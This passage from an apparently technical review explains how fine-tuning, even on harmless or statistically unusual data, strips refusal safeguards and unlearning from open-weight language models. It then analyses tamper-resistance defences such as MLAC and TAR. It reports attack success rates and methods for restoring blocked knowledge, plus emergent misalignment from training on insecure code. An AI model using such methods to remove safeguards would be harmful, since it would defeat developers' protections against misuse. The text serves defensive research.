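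If refusal depends on so few weights, a developer might try to protect it by keeping them fixed. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the most safety-critical weights while they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions. With ten training examples, freezing 67% of all weights reduced the attack success rate from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, the same freeze only reduced it from 94% to 89%, and freezing 48% of the weights made no difference. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning builds new pathways around the original safety mechanism, which is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't show any such pathway.

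A small safety region doesn't by itself explain why safeguards are fragile. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that if fine-tuning moved the weights in random directions, it would rarely disturb such a region, and safety would usually survive. In practice, safety losses are common and rapid, and they vary with the task, so something must steer ordinary training into the directions that refusal depends on.

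One plausible explanation, from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues' *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), is that the directions in a model's weights that matter for safety also matter for learning in general. The researchers took the weight changes between base and safety-trained versions of five Llama and Qwen models and extracted the strongest directions. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained versions on harmful answers or on maths problems. The weight changes from harmful training did not lie more along these "safety" directions than those from maths training did. But when the researchers kept only the part of a weight change that lay along them, it made the model more harmful after harmful training, and better at maths after maths training, than an equally large part along random directions did.

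They also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data, then removed the supposed safety directions from the resulting weight change. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, while accuracy in maths fell faster. Removing these directions would therefore not have helped a defender filter out the harmful part of an update.

Wei and colleagues' own results reduce the apparent conflict between the two papers. When they deleted the weights most important for refusal, including those that ordinary tasks also need, average accuracy dropped to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Most of the weights behind refusal therefore seem to be shared with ordinary tasks, while a small remainder seems fairly specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear directions, in models of up to seven billion parameters, so safety could still be separable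 in some other way.

### Why harmless data is enough

Shared machinery would also help explain why training on harmless data can remove refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a public collection of everyday instructions. They tested whether the models refused harmful requests, and measured general ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%.

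| Model and training | Measure | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, full-parameter | Attack success | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1, full-parameter | MMLU accuracy | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1, LoRA | Attack success | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1, LoRA | MMLU accuracy | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5, full-parameter | Attack success | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
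| Qwen2.5, full-parameter | MMLU accuracy | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | Attack success | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | MMLU accuracy | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. Two versions of Llama-3.1 that initially refused every test request ended at 85.7% and 59.6% after 100 harmless examples with full-parameter fine-tuning. LoRA did much less damage, at least with small amounts of harmless data. (Ten harmful examples with LoRA were enough to break Qwen2.5 in the RefusalGuard experiments.)

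Guo and colleagues describe the loss of refusal as selective, with only mild damage to other abilities. That fits Qwen2.5 after 100 examples fairly well, but it fits Llama-3.1 less well, since that model lost almost 14 points on MMLU. After 5,000 examples Llama-3.1 was close to guessing, so by then the training was damaging the model in general.

Their explanation is that safety training controls how a model's internal signal of harm reaches its output, and that harmless fine-tuning disrupts this routing in the last layers. To locate the disruption, they measured how sensitive the correct response is to small changes in the weights:

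$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top},\qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The response yᵢ is a refusal for harmful requests and the right answer for science questions. The largest eigenvalue of F, the Fisher information matrix, gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Before the extra safety training, that direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions, which supports the older claim that refusal depends on few directions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in one component of the final layer had grown by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for science questions. Because this growth was measured after the fine-tuning, it could be a result of the damage rather than its cause.

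The researchers also converted the hidden states at each layer into scores for possible first words. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. Replacing the final layer's hidden state with the one from the safety-trained model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. A high figure was almost guaranteed, because the model turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next word. The same replacement had less effect at earlier layers, which is more informative. Evidently the later layers of the fine-tuned model can override a state that would have led the original model to refuse.

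Refusal is also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, they needed 50. Making replies start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the attack success rate without any training, from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The researchers conclude that the internal basis of safety survives fine-tuning. The second result is weak evidence for that, because base models without any safety training react to an apologetic opening in the same way. What survives may simply be knowledge from pre-training. Either way, an honest developer can repair accidental damage with a few safety examples, but an attacker won't add them.

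Some harmless examples weaken a model's safeguards far more than others. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, graded replies for harmfulness from 1 (harmless) to 5. Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 1.18 before fine-tuning and between 1.13 and 1.21 after training on 100 random harmless examples. After training on 100 harmless but statistically unusual examples, it averaged between 3.47 and 3.71, about the same as after training on openly harmful data (3.55).

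Random examples were nearly harmless in Guan and colleagues' experiments but removed most refusals in Guo and colleagues'. The two teams used different models, training settings and measures, and Guan and colleagues found that the damage depends on the size of the gradient steps, so neither result reliably predicts what will happen in a new case. Guo and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 on 100 examples that two ranking methods, one of them Guan's, rated least risky. Attack success still reached 53% to 71%. Removing unusual examples from a customer's data can therefore reduce the damage but won't reliably prevent it. Adding safety examples may work better. In Guan and colleagues' tests, as few as five lowered the harmfulness score.

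Researchers do not agree on why harmless training makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. One simple possibility, based on the first-token account, is that replies in an instruction dataset almost always begin by answering, so training makes the model more likely to begin any reply that way. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) instead points to attention heads, components that pass information between tokens. Some of the heads involved in refusal are also involved in making up facts, so training that reduces errors can also weaken refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists two further proposals from the literature. One is "elasticity", a model's tendency to fall back towards its pre-trained behaviour because pre-training used so much more data. The other is similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety training data, although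 *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* disputes that similarity explains the pattern. Several of these mechanisms could operate together, and finding that two functions overlap does not show which one causes the loss of refusal.

### Where the account does not fit

The coding model in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* often produced harmful content even though it was likely to start with a refusal. This is hard to explain by opening words alone, so fine-tuning must have changed something later in the reply.

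Emergent misalignment poses a different difficulty. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure computer code made it misaligned on unrelated questions. The same code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational. Giordani argued in 2025 that such training erodes existing alignment and does not teach new behaviour, which would fit the suppression account. But erosion alone doesn't explain why presenting the code as educational protects the model. The effect can also be small. Nine open models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without that training.

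Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with about seven or eight billion parameters. Guo and colleagues leave open whether their routing explanation holds for the largest models, or for models whose safety training used other kinds of reinforcement learning.

### Restoring, relearning and learning

Fine-tuning can restore behaviour the model refuses, bring back knowledge the developer tried to remove, or teach the model something new. Suppression explains the first case well. The model already has the answers to later questions, so the attacker's examples don't need to contain them. A few gradient steps can be enough, and the examples don't need to be about anything dangerous, as the harmless datasets show.

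How much training it takes to undo knowledge restriction depends on what the unlearning did to the weights. If it only hid the knowledge, training on part of a subject may bring back the rest, including facts that are missing from the attacker's data. If it removed the knowledge, the model can regain only what those data teach or what it can infer from them. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by training the model on some topics and testing it on unrelated ones in the same domain. A low exam score before the attack is compatible with both. In Casper and colleagues' review, ordinary unlearning failed within dozens of training steps, which suggests that these methods often hid more knowledge than they removed.

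Teaching a model something entirely new should need the most data. A gradient step contains information only about the examples used to calculate it, so the attacker has to find or write material that covers the subject. For a dangerous subject, that may be the hardest part of the attack. This ranking is based on how training works and on separate experiments with different models, so it gives little indication of how large the differences are.

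A refusal safeguard leaves the ability it blocks in the model's weights, so a defence has to withstand every form of training that might restore access to it. Delaying attackers is a more realistic aim than stopping them permanently. In all 72 of Zloczower and colleagues' attacks on defended models, harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start. Removing the knowledge itself could achieve more, because the attacker would have to supply what is missing. Even then, the attacker would need to do no more work than it takes to teach the same material to another available model, since they could switch to that model instead.

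## How can a model be trained against simulated fine-tuning attacks?

A developer can run a fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model during training, measure how well it worked, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. After many rounds, the released model should resist harmful fine-tuning, ideally including attacks the developer never simulated. The best-known version for language models is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues posted in 2024 and published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. It combines two older ideas, adversarial training and meta-learning.

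### Adversarial training and meta-learning

Adversarial training started as a way to protect classifiers from manipulated inputs. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* traces it to Goodfellow and colleagues, who in 2014 described training as a game with two loops. The inner loop alters the input to raise the classifier's loss, and the outer loop changes the weights to lower it again. Against fine-tuning attacks, the inner loop alters the weights instead:

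$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big[L(\theta+\delta,\,x,\,y)\big]$$

Here L is the loss on the defender's examples, δ is the attacker's change to the weights, and 𝒮 is the set of changes the defender prepares for. For images, the corresponding set usually contains only very small changes to the pixels. Full-parameter fine-tuning has no such natural limit, so the defender fixes a number of training steps and uses the weight change they produce as δ.

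Meta-learning chooses a model's weights according to how the model will perform after further training. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wanted models that are easy to fine-tune. Their algorithm, MAML, looks for starting weights that give a low loss on each of many tasks i after one or a few gradient steps on that task. With one step of size α, the objective is

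$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i L_i\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) includes a test problem in which a network must reconstruct a sine wave from ten points. The average of many randomly shifted sine waves is zero everywhere, and a network trained with MAML outputs roughly zero until someone fine-tunes it. After fine-tuning on ten points, it closely fits the whole wave. A network's current outputs therefore don't show how quickly it can learn. Likewise, a defender can't tell from the outputs of a model that has "forgotten" biosecurity how quickly it would relearn the subject. The defender wants weights that make relearning slow.

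### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, turned MAML around. They wanted a model that stays useful for its intended task but is so hard to adapt to a harmful one that an attacker would rather start from scratch. They measure the attacker's advantage with n harmful training examples as

$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta_r,D_n)\big)$$

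D_n is the attacker's data, ℱ is the set of training procedures the attacker can try, M is performance on the harmful task, and θ_r is random weights. The defence succeeds completely if the advantage is zero or less, because the released weights are then no more useful to the attacker than random ones.

Their algorithm is called meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. In each round it trains a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps, and then updates the original weights:

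$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\ell^{\,d}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{\,h}_k\Big)$$

ℓʰ_k is the loss on the harmful task after k attack steps, and the minus sign in front of the sum means that the update raises this loss. ℓᵈ is the loss on the desired task, which the update lowers. Without the ℓᵈ term, the easiest way to raise the harmful loss would be to ruin the whole network. The simulated attacker also improves over time, since MLAC trains the attacker's output layer and step size to minimize the harmful loss.

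When a task has only two possible answers, a model that is always wrong has a very high loss, but an attacker can reverse its answers to get the correct ones. Henderson and colleagues therefore correct for reversed answers before they calculate the harmful loss.

The experiments with MLAC used professional biographies. The desired task was identifying a person's profession, and the harmful task was inferring their gender. All pronouns were replaced with "they", because on the original text even a random network exceeded 90% accuracy on gender after ten examples. The model was BERT-tiny, a very small language model that classifies text, and it was trained for 50,000 rounds. The test attackers could then try 50 combinations of training settings and train for up to 1,000 steps.

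Simulating attacks of just 16 steps kept these attackers close to the performance of a random network. With no simulated steps, MLAC is essentially an older method that removes information about gender from the model without accounting for later fine-tuning, and that method had no apparent effect once an attacker fine-tuned the model. This difference is good evidence that the simulated training provided the protection, at least on this task.

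In other respects, the experiment is very different from defending a modern chatbot. The defender knew the harmful task in advance, had data for it, and included the profession task in training. Henderson and colleagues left larger models, and attacks that use small added components such as adapter layers, to future work.

Tamirisa and colleagues later adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B. Training diverged until they capped the harmful loss. Even with the cap, the model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions averaged 50.6% after fine-tuning attacks, compared with 35.2% for TAR.

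### TAR step by step

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering. To restrict knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use a method they call random mapping. It gives every token a fixed random vector r and trains the model so that its hidden states h on text from the dangerous domain line up with those vectors:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{TR}}\left[1-\left|\frac{h_\theta(x)\cdot r(x)}{\lVert h_\theta(x)\rVert\,\lVert r(x)\rVert}\right|\right]+L_{LM}(\theta;\,D_{retain})$$

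D_TR contains text from the dangerous domain and D_retain contains other text. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the random vector, so the bracket reaches zero when the two lie along the same line. L_LM is the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps the model fluent on everything else. For refusal, the initial safeguard is Llama-3-8B-Instruct's existing refusal training.

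Adversarial training then proceeds in rounds:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Score the attacked copy on held-out text with the tamper-resistance loss, and calculate the gradient of that loss.
3. Discard the copy and go back to the weights as they were before the attack.
4. Calculate the gradient of the retain loss at those weights. This loss keeps the model's ordinary abilities in place.
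5. Multiply each gradient by its own constant, add them together, and take one step from the pre-attack weights.

Knowledge restriction takes 750 rounds and refusal takes 100. Every simulated attack uses full-parameter fine-tuning. Together, the rounds minimise

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{attack\sim\mathcal{A}_{train}}\Big[L_{TR}\big(attack(\theta);\,D_{TR}\big)\Big]+\lambda_{retain}\,L_{retain}(\theta;\,D_{retain})$$

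Tamirisa and colleagues set λ_TR, the weight on the tamper-resistance loss, to 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and to 3 for chemical security, with λ_retain, the weight on preserving ordinary capabilities, at 1 throughout. For refusal they set λ_TR to only 0.1, but that value isn't comparable with the others because the loss measures something different. In refusal training, it measures whether a copy of the model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer after a simulated attack. The loss for the three knowledge domains measures how evenly the attacked copy spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

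The tamper-resistance loss must be computed on text that the attacked copy of the model has not just trained on. For each dangerous domain, the simulated attackers train on 80% of the data, and the loss uses the other 20%. This split follows advice from Nichol and colleagues, whose first-order meta-learning did worse when the data was not properly separated.

TAR minimises an average over a short list of attacks, six for each domain, but the defender needs to withstand the worst attack within the budget. A model can do well on that average and still fail against an attack that isn't on the list.

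### The first-order shortcut

In step 5, TAR takes a gradient calculated at the attacked weights and applies it to the weights from before the attack. That is an approximation. The exact gradient has to account for the attack itself, because a change in the starting weights also changes every later step of the attack. For plain gradient descent with step size α, the derivation by Nichol and colleagues gives

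$$g_{exact}=(I-\alpha H_0)(I-\alpha H_1)\cdots(I-\alpha H_{63})\,\nabla L_{TR}(\theta_{64})$$

where θ₆₄ stands for the weights after 64 attack steps, and H_j is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step j, which describes how the loss curves there. The first-order shortcut replaces the whole product with the identity matrix I, leaving only ∇L_TR(θ₆₄).

The shortcut saves a lot of memory. Calculating the exact product requires the weights at every step of the attack. At two bytes per weight, one copy of an eight-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, so storing the weights for 64 steps takes 1,024 gigabytes. Tamirisa and colleagues trained on eight Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 in total. A program could store the copies elsewhere or recalculate them, but either would slow down training that already takes a lot of computation.

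A toy case, far simpler than any language model, shows how large the error can be. Suppose the model has a single weight θ and the attacker's loss is θ²/2. The gradient is θ, so with a step size of 0.1 each attack step multiplies the weight by 0.9. After 64 steps,

$$\theta_{64}=0.9^{64}\,\theta_0\approx 0.001\,\theta_0$$

If the defender moves the starting weight by 1, the endpoint moves by about 0.001. The shortcut sets that sensitivity to 1, which overstates the defender's influence by a factor of more than 800.

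The shortcut gets the update's direction right when there is only one weight, but it may not when there are many, because its error depends on curvature. If the loss curves a hundred times less in some other direction than the toy loss does, the true sensitivity there is 0.999⁶⁴, or about 0.94, and the shortcut is nearly correct. If the loss curves downwards as strongly as the toy loss curves upwards, the sensitivity is 1.1⁶⁴, or about 446, and the shortcut understates it. An update that treats all three directions alike can point in a quite different direction from the exact gradient.

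The toy case doesn't measure the error in TAR. In a real network the curvature varies by direction and changes during the attack, and TAR's simulated attackers use an optimiser that rescales the gradients, so a step size of 0.1 has no direct counterpart. The toy loss also has a single minimum, which the attacker moves towards from every starting point, while a network's loss surface can have the plateaus the defender is looking for, where an attack stalls.

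In ordinary meta-learning, the shortcut of leaving out second derivatives works about as well as using exact gradients. Finn and colleagues compared the two on an image-recognition test with five categories. With one example per category, accuracy was 48.07% with the shortcut and 48.70% without it. With five examples per category, it was 63.15% with the shortcut and 63.11% without it. These differences are well within the margin of error, and the shortcut made the network's computation about 33% faster. One explanation they offer is that common networks are almost linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are close to zero.

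But MAML is meant for one or a few gradient steps, and TAR simulates 64. Nichol and colleagues' analysis of why the shortcut works holds only when the step size times the number of steps is small, and in the toy case that product is 6.4. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) shows that the shortcut adds an error to the gradient and gives the conditions under which that error doesn't affect convergence.

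The shortcut has also caused trouble in practice. *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2023), a paper on networks that plan delivery routes, reports that training with first-order gradients was unstable and suggests that these gradients may have deviated too far from the exact ones. The fix was to start with exact gradients and switch to the shortcut later, which would be hard to do with billions of weights.

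The best evidence that TAR's approximate gradient is good enough comes from the training itself. The approximation affects only the direction of each update. The tamper-resistance loss is still measured exactly, on a copy of the model that has gone through the attack. In the knowledge experiments, that loss was low at every step of the simulated attacks by the end of the 750 rounds, so the approximate updates did improve the weights. An exact gradient might have found better weights, or the same weights sooner, but Tamirisa and colleagues did not run that comparison.

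### Many attacks from one

A defence should work however long the attacker trains, so TAR needs to simulate attacks of different lengths. Running each one separately would be wasteful. A 64-step attack passes through the same weights at which a 4-step or an 8-step attack would have stopped, and TAR scores the copy at several of these points along the way. (MLAC does much the same when it averages the harmful loss over all K steps.)

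If TAR scores the model after every fourth step of a 64-step attack, it gets 16 attacked models. Sixteen separate attacks of those lengths would take 4 + 8 + … + 64 = 544 steps. The 16 models all come from one attack with one dataset and one step size, so they add variety only in attack length. TAR scores them all on the same held-out text, which reduces random variation in the gradient.

Memory is again a constraint, so Tamirisa and colleagues calculate a gradient at each point and add it to a running total. If they instead averaged the 16 losses and calculated one gradient, as is usual, the program would have to keep a record of all 16 calculations until the end. They also move the data that the outer training needs between updates into the computer's main memory while the simulated attack runs.

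Even so, most of the computation goes into simulated attacks that the developer discards. Over 750 rounds, TAR takes 48,000 attack steps to make 750 updates to the model.

### Longer simulated attacks

Training against longer simulated attacks gave longer protection. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version by fine-tuning it on biosecurity text for 1,000 steps. In every version the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau before falling, and longer simulated attacks made the plateau higher and the fall later. In another test of the 64-step version, the attacker's loss never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps. A loss of 7 corresponds to a probability of about 0.0009 for the correct token. A model trained with a conventional unlearning method lost its protection in under 20 steps.

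Those thousand steps aren't guaranteed. A bug in the software used for the first release made the test attacks present their data only in orders already used in training. After fixing it, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different orders. The plateau held for about 500 steps each time, but after that the results varied.

It isn't obvious why 64 simulated steps should protect against 500. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* offers a partial explanation, an upper bound on the relative error σ of the first-order gradient when the real attack is longer than the simulated one:

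$$\sigma\le\eta\,\big(M_-T_{test}+M_+G\,(T_{test}-T_{train})\big)+O(\eta^2)$$

T_train and T_test are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, and η is the step size. M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the attacker's and defender's losses curve, and G limits the ratio between their gradients. A longer simulation reduces T_test − T_train, which tightens the bound.

For TAR's experiment, though, the improvement is small. Against a 1,000-step attack, going from 8 simulated steps to 64 reduces the gap by about 6%, from 992 to 936, and leaves M₋T_test unchanged. The bound also assumes that the simulated and real attackers use the same data. It gives a reason to prefer longer simulations, but it doesn't explain why the plateaus lasted so much longer.

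TAR is hard to use in practice because simulating a new attack for every update takes a lot of compute. The same paper proposes PATCHER, which runs one long attack, records the total change δ in the weights, and reuses it for k updates. Each update trains the model to give safe answers both at its current weights and with δ added. According to the paper's analysis, reusing δ adds an error that grows with k but is multiplied by η², so it should stay small until k gets large.

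TAR did badly in that paper's tests, which used full-parameter attacks on the refusals of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After the attacks, the TAR version answered between 72% and 97% of harmful requests, depending on the attacker's data and the test set. The version with no special defence answered between 25% and 76%, and beat TAR in all nine comparisons. The PATCHER version answered between 16% and 71%. These figures come from the developers of a competing method. They also cover only refusal, which was always TAR's weaker application, so they are little evidence of how well TAR restricts knowledge. They suggest that TAR is difficult to transfer to a new model and setting.

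### What each part contributes

Tamirisa and colleagues also trained versions of TAR, each with one component missing. The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%. The figures after attack are averages over 26 attacks.

| Version | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard, no adversarial training | 27.3% | 61.6% |
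| Adversarial training, no initial safeguard | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Full TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Random mapping alone hides the knowledge about as well as the full method does, until someone fine-tunes the model. Accuracy then returns most of the way to its original level. Almost all the resistance to tampering comes from training against simulated attacks, which keeps accuracy after an attack at about 35% with or without random mapping.

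Without the initial safeguard, the model was almost 12 points less accurate on biosecurity questions after an attack than before it, even though the attack trained it to recover that knowledge. This happened because the tamper-resistance loss applies only to attacked copies of the model, so it doesn't directly train the unattacked model to give wrong answers. The initial safeguard closes this gap. It lowers accuracy by 19.2 points before an attack but changes it by only 0.3 points afterwards.

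## Why maximise entropy instead of the attacker's loss?

For knowledge restriction, TAR maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Fine-tuning works by lowering the cross-entropy on the attacker's text, so the more obvious defence is to maximise that cross-entropy after every simulated attack, as Henderson and colleagues did in MLAC. Tamirisa and colleagues chose entropy because, when they tried maximising cross-entropy on a large language model, training could diverge, and the attacker's loss rose only in the first few simulated steps, while later steps stayed easy for the attacker.

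### Two faults of maximising cross-entropy

Cross-entropy has no upper limit. It is 6.9 if the model gives the correct token a probability of one in a thousand, 13.8 at one in a million and 20.7 at one in a billion. A defender who maximises it can always gain more by lowering that probability, p. The gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, so it gets closer to 1 as the model gets more wrong. *SOPHON* (2024), which describes a similar defence for image models, gives this as the reason training diverges. For stable training, the gradient should shrink as the defender gets closer to the goal, but here it grows.

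Unlearning researchers had encountered the same problem without simulating any attacks. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that when training did nothing but maximise cross-entropy on the forget set, the model's usefulness quickly dropped to zero, forgetting improved only briefly, and the output turned into gibberish. Each gradient step can move the output by a constant amount, so the model's distance from its starting point can grow linearly with the number of steps.

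A cap on the loss stops the runaway growth but doesn't fix the second fault. Tamirisa and colleagues set the cap at 11.76, the loss of a model that gives every token in Llama-3's vocabulary the same probability. They ran TAR for 750 rounds with capped cross-entropy and again with entropy, and plotted the losses during the simulated attacks. With cross-entropy, the attacker's loss rose only at the very start of an attack and soon came down again. With entropy, the defender eventually reached the target at every step of the attack.

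The cap on the loss rules out one explanation for the pattern in their plot, which is that a very high loss at one point can make up for low losses elsewhere. Without the cap, if TAR measures the loss at 16 points along an attack, a loss of 160 at one point and 1 at the other 15 averages about 11, almost as good for the defender as a loss of 11 everywhere. They report the pattern without explaining it, but the defence may have raised the loss in a way that was easy to reverse. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that lowering the correct token's probability may only move it to one other token, such as a synonym, which leaves the model wrong but just as confident as before.

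### What entropy measures

The entropy of a model's prediction is

$$H(p)=-\sum_{v=1}^{V} p_v\log p_v$$

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p_v is the probability of token v. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, log V, if all tokens are equally likely. Unlike cross-entropy, it doesn't depend on which token is correct. A vocabulary of only four tokens is enough to show the difference:

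| Prediction | Correct token | Other three tokens | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 0.997 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.001 | 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.02 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

A defender who maximises cross-entropy prefers the confidently wrong model, but that model still contains information about the correct answer, because avoiding the correct token requires identifying it. MLAC's correction for reversed answers dealt with the two-answer version of this problem. The uniform model's output contains no such information. Its cross-entropy is lower in this example only because the vocabulary is small. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so a uniform prediction's cross-entropy and entropy are both log 128,256, or about 11.76.

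High entropy also limits how far the attacker can reduce the loss. If one token has probability q, entropy is highest when all the others share the remainder equally, so

$$H\le -q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)+(1-q)\log(V-1)$$

With Llama-3's vocabulary, if the entropy at a position is 11, no token can have a probability above about 9%. The cross-entropy loss there is therefore at least 2.4, whichever token is correct. This lower bound drops quickly as entropy falls. At half the maximum entropy, one token could have a probability of 56%, and the loss could be as low as 0.6.

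Entropy is also easier to optimise. Its derivative with respect to a token's score is −p_v(log p_v + H), which is zero when all probabilities are equal, so the gradient fades as the prediction approaches uniform. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, recommend the same objective for ordinary unlearning and note that it is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform prediction. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) gets a similar effect by training the scores to be equal. Some gradient remains until the prediction is exactly uniform, and *BLADE* (2026) removes it by switching the objective off once entropy reaches a chosen fraction of the maximum.

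Another way to prevent divergence is to minimise −log(1 − p), where p is the correct token's probability, because the gradient fades as p approaches zero. *SOPHON* uses this loss on image classifiers, where it blocks one chosen task and can leave other uses of the same pictures intact. A loss that makes the output uniform needs no labels but blocks every classification task on those pictures. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted *SOPHON* to Llama-3 with the −log(1 − p) loss, they couldn't get a usable model despite heavy tuning.

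### A high loss along the whole attack

TAR's tamper-resistance loss for knowledge restriction is the negative of the average entropy, measured on held-out text of T tokens after k steps of a simulated attack:

$$L_{TR}(\theta_k)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H\big(p_{\theta_k}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The attacker minimises cross-entropy, and the defender looks for starting weights that keep entropy high even after the attacker's training. Because TAR calculates this loss at many values of k, the defender gains little from weights that protect only the first few steps. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as flattening the attacker's loss curve at a high value, rather than only raising its starting point.

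The 1,000-step biosecurity attack in which the attacker's loss never fell below 7 fits this aim. Entropy stayed close to its maximum of 11.76 for about the first 200 steps. The attacker's cross-entropy fell somewhat during those steps, then levelled off. The later predictions were therefore no longer uniform, but they weren't useful either. In some other runs, the model didn't resist the attack for as long.

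### Entropy without simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues also tested maximising entropy without simulating attacks. Their Max Entropy baseline maximises entropy on the forget set and minimises ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%. The figures after attack are averages over 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other domains.

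| Domain | No defence | Max Entropy, before attack | Max Entropy, after | TAR, before attack | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 33.2% | 65.8% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.7% | 41.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

In biosecurity, Max Entropy removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of it, so high entropy at release evidently gives little protection. Max Entropy and TAR also differ in their initial safeguard, but this probably doesn't explain their different results, because accuracy after attack was almost the same when TAR was tested earlier without that safeguard.

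A uniform prediction does not slow the attacker down. With 128,256 equally likely tokens, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has a magnitude of 0.99999, just below its maximum of 1, so the training signal to raise that score is almost as strong as it can be. How fast the model recovers depends on how much the scores change when the weights do.

The extreme case is a model whose last layer multiplies a vector of features φ(x), computed by the earlier layers, by a matrix W. If the defender sets W to zero, every score is zero and entropy is at its maximum for any text. But the features are untouched, and one gradient step of size η on a single example raises the correct token's score for that text by

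$$\eta\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)\lVert\varphi(x)\rVert^2$$

Texts with similar features benefit too. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction of this kind to prove, more generally, that measuring what a model reveals at release can't guarantee slow recovery, however low the result. The model's internal representation contains no information about the correct answers, yet in a special case one gradient step can recover them. Any guarantee therefore also has to limit how the model changes during training. TAR simulates attacks to try to control this, but comes with no proof that it succeeds.

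### Why refusal needs a different loss

High entropy would be the wrong target for refusal. A model that spread its probability evenly after a harmful request would reply with random tokens, when the developer wants it to decline. Refusals are also very predictable, as the stock openings of Llama-2's replies showed. Yuan and colleagues make a related distinction between untargeted unlearning, where the model only has to avoid revealing the forgotten material, and targeted unlearning, where it should give a specified reply such as "I don't know". Maximising entropy suits only untargeted unlearning.

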